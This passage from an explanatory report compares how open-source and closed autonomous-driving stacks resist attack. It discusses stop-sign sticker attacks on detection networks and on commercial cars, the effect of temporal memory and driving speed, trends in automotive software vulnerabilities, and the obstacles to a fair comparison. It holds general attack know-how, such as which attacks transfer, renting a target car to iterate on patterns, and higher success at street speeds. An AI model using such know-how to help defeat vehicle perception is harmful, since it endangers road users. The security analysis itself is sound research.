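| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

RP2 drops so far on its own network because it fooled only 10% of frames taken between five and ten metres from the sign. At that range, the car has an easy chance to detect the sign, however well the attack works at other distances.

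The table also shows that knowing the network doesn't guarantee a better attack. SIB did much better on the network it was designed for, but once memory is taken into account, RP2 and FTE did worse on theirs than on the others. The networks differ in age and design, so these results don't isolate how much access to the weights helps an attacker. They do suggest that the original teams optimised for the wrong thing, since they hadn't designed their programs to avoid a weak stretch.

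SIB can also create a sign that isn't there, which was a bigger problem. With memory taken into account, this version succeeded an estimated 64.2% of the time on networks it was not designed for. The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks tried on it, and the only car that was fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

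The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. If a car can see a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only two at 35 mph. By the formula, an attack that works 90% of the time in each one-second period would hide the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. This calculation is rough because it treats the periods as independent, when in fact consecutive images look alike. Even so, a car that resists an attack in a parking garage could still be vulnerable to it at street speeds.

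### What carries over from open stacks

The sign study suggests that an attack that works on published software may not work on a commercial car. Commercial cars run code between the network and the driver that outsiders can't see, and this code can undo an attack that fools the network in most frames. The altered traffic cone, for example, could be much less effective against an unrelated commercial system than it was against Apollo and Autoware.AI.

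But the study did not test attacks from research on Apollo, Autoware or openpilot. The three sign attacks came from work on separate detection networks, and their designers mostly measured success by counting the frames in which the attack worked. Sato and colleagues judged the openpilot road patch by whether the car left its lane. That kind of result may carry over better to cars with closed software, but the patch has not been tested on one.

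A closed system is also not necessarily harder to fool. The car that failed did so on every drive, under an attack that had seldom transferred to academic networks. Wang and colleagues could only guess why. For example, the manufacturer might have tuned the software to avoid false alarms, or the network might be old.

Secrecy does make an attack less certain to work, because someone who puts stickers on a stop sign can't know which passing cars will miss it. But an attacker targeting one car model can rent one and try several patterns. Testing a car with 14 different signs took the researchers only a little over two hours.

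The researchers told all four manufacturers but don't report a fix. They agreed not to reveal which car had which result, so an owner of one of the five models can't tell from the study whether their car is the vulnerable one. With openpilot, anyone can check which version a published attack worked on.

### Vulnerabilities outside the driving code

Attackers may not need to target the driving software at all. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software reported between 2022 and September 2024. About 45% had a high severity rating, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. The share involving apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with earlier research. It is now more than a third, according to McRae (2026), in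 *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*.

*Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), an overlapping count of 1,663 records from 2018 to September 2024, shows a similar trend. From 2022, reports about chips and embedded systems fell, while those about phone apps, charging software and dealership systems rose.

These flaws can affect many cars at once, whereas a road patch affects only the cars that drive over it. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) describes how, in 2022, researchers got into several manufacturers' internal systems through poorly secured online interfaces and retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles.

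The published figures don't show that driving code carries only a small part of the risk, because they don't single it out and a share of reports is different from a share of harm. Outsiders can test a website from home, but to test a closed car's driving software they need the car and often its firmware, so they will report more flaws in websites. Learned errors also rarely get a vulnerability record. There seems to be none for the road patch attack on openpilot, for example.

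The figures show that publishing the driving code affects only part of a vehicle's security. A shuttle company that runs Autoware may still rely on closed software in its booking app, remote control centre and supplier's modem. A car whose driving code is entirely secret may contain open-source libraries with known flaws. The Gothenburg and Chalmers researchers scanned 20 repositories of automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries, though Nordqvist points out that this doesn't mean the flaws are exploitable in any particular car.

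Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, recommends separating the systems that control the vehicle from entertainment and other connected functions. This separation would help whether or not the driving code is public.

### Obstacles to comparing open with closed

None of these studies ran the same attack on an open stack and a closed car under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues tested closed cars and academic networks but no open stack. The MetAdv platform might allow such a comparison, but its demonstration paper doesn't include one.

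Comparing the number of flaws found so far would be misleading, because open stacks get much more attention. Suppose two systems each have 20 flaws, and any team that studies a system has a 5% chance of finding each one. If 50 teams study the open system, they will find about 18. If only five study the closed system, they will find four or five. The open system would look four times worse even though the two are equally secure.

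Published results are also difficult to compare because a comparison would often set an old version of one system against a new version of another. Anyone can still download the version of openpilot that Sato and colleagues attacked and repeat the test. Each update replaces a Tesla's software, however, so a researcher today would struggle to find a car still running the 2018 release.

The hardware differs too. The Model S in the 2019 study, for example, had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. If a car resists an attack, the reason may be its extra sensors rather than whether its code is open or secret.

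Some companies also delivered repairs much faster than others. Tesla sent its 2016 update to cars over the air, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to announce a recall and Mobileye's older cameras apparently got no fix. All three systems were closed, so the speed of repair depended on how the company had built its cars and whether it thought the flaw was worth fixing.

Secrecy about fixes makes the security of closed systems especially hard to judge. Tesla may have retrained its lane detection after the sticker attack without announcing it, or it may have changed nothing. Outsiders could repeat the attack on a newer car, but if it failed, they wouldn't know whether Tesla had fixed the flaw or the attack didn't suit the new network.

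A better experiment might test both systems in the same car. openpilot works in many cars that have their own lane centring, so researchers could drive one of them over the same patch, first with the factory system and then with openpilot. The road, tyres and driver would be the same, but the cameras would differ. The result would still apply only to those two products, and researchers would need many such pairs to draw any conclusion about openness itself.

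Accident statistics don't measure how well a closed system resists attack. Waymo's closed system has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, but that rate reflects ordinary safety on roads where attacks are rare. It would also exclude any attack that stranded a car without hurting anyone.
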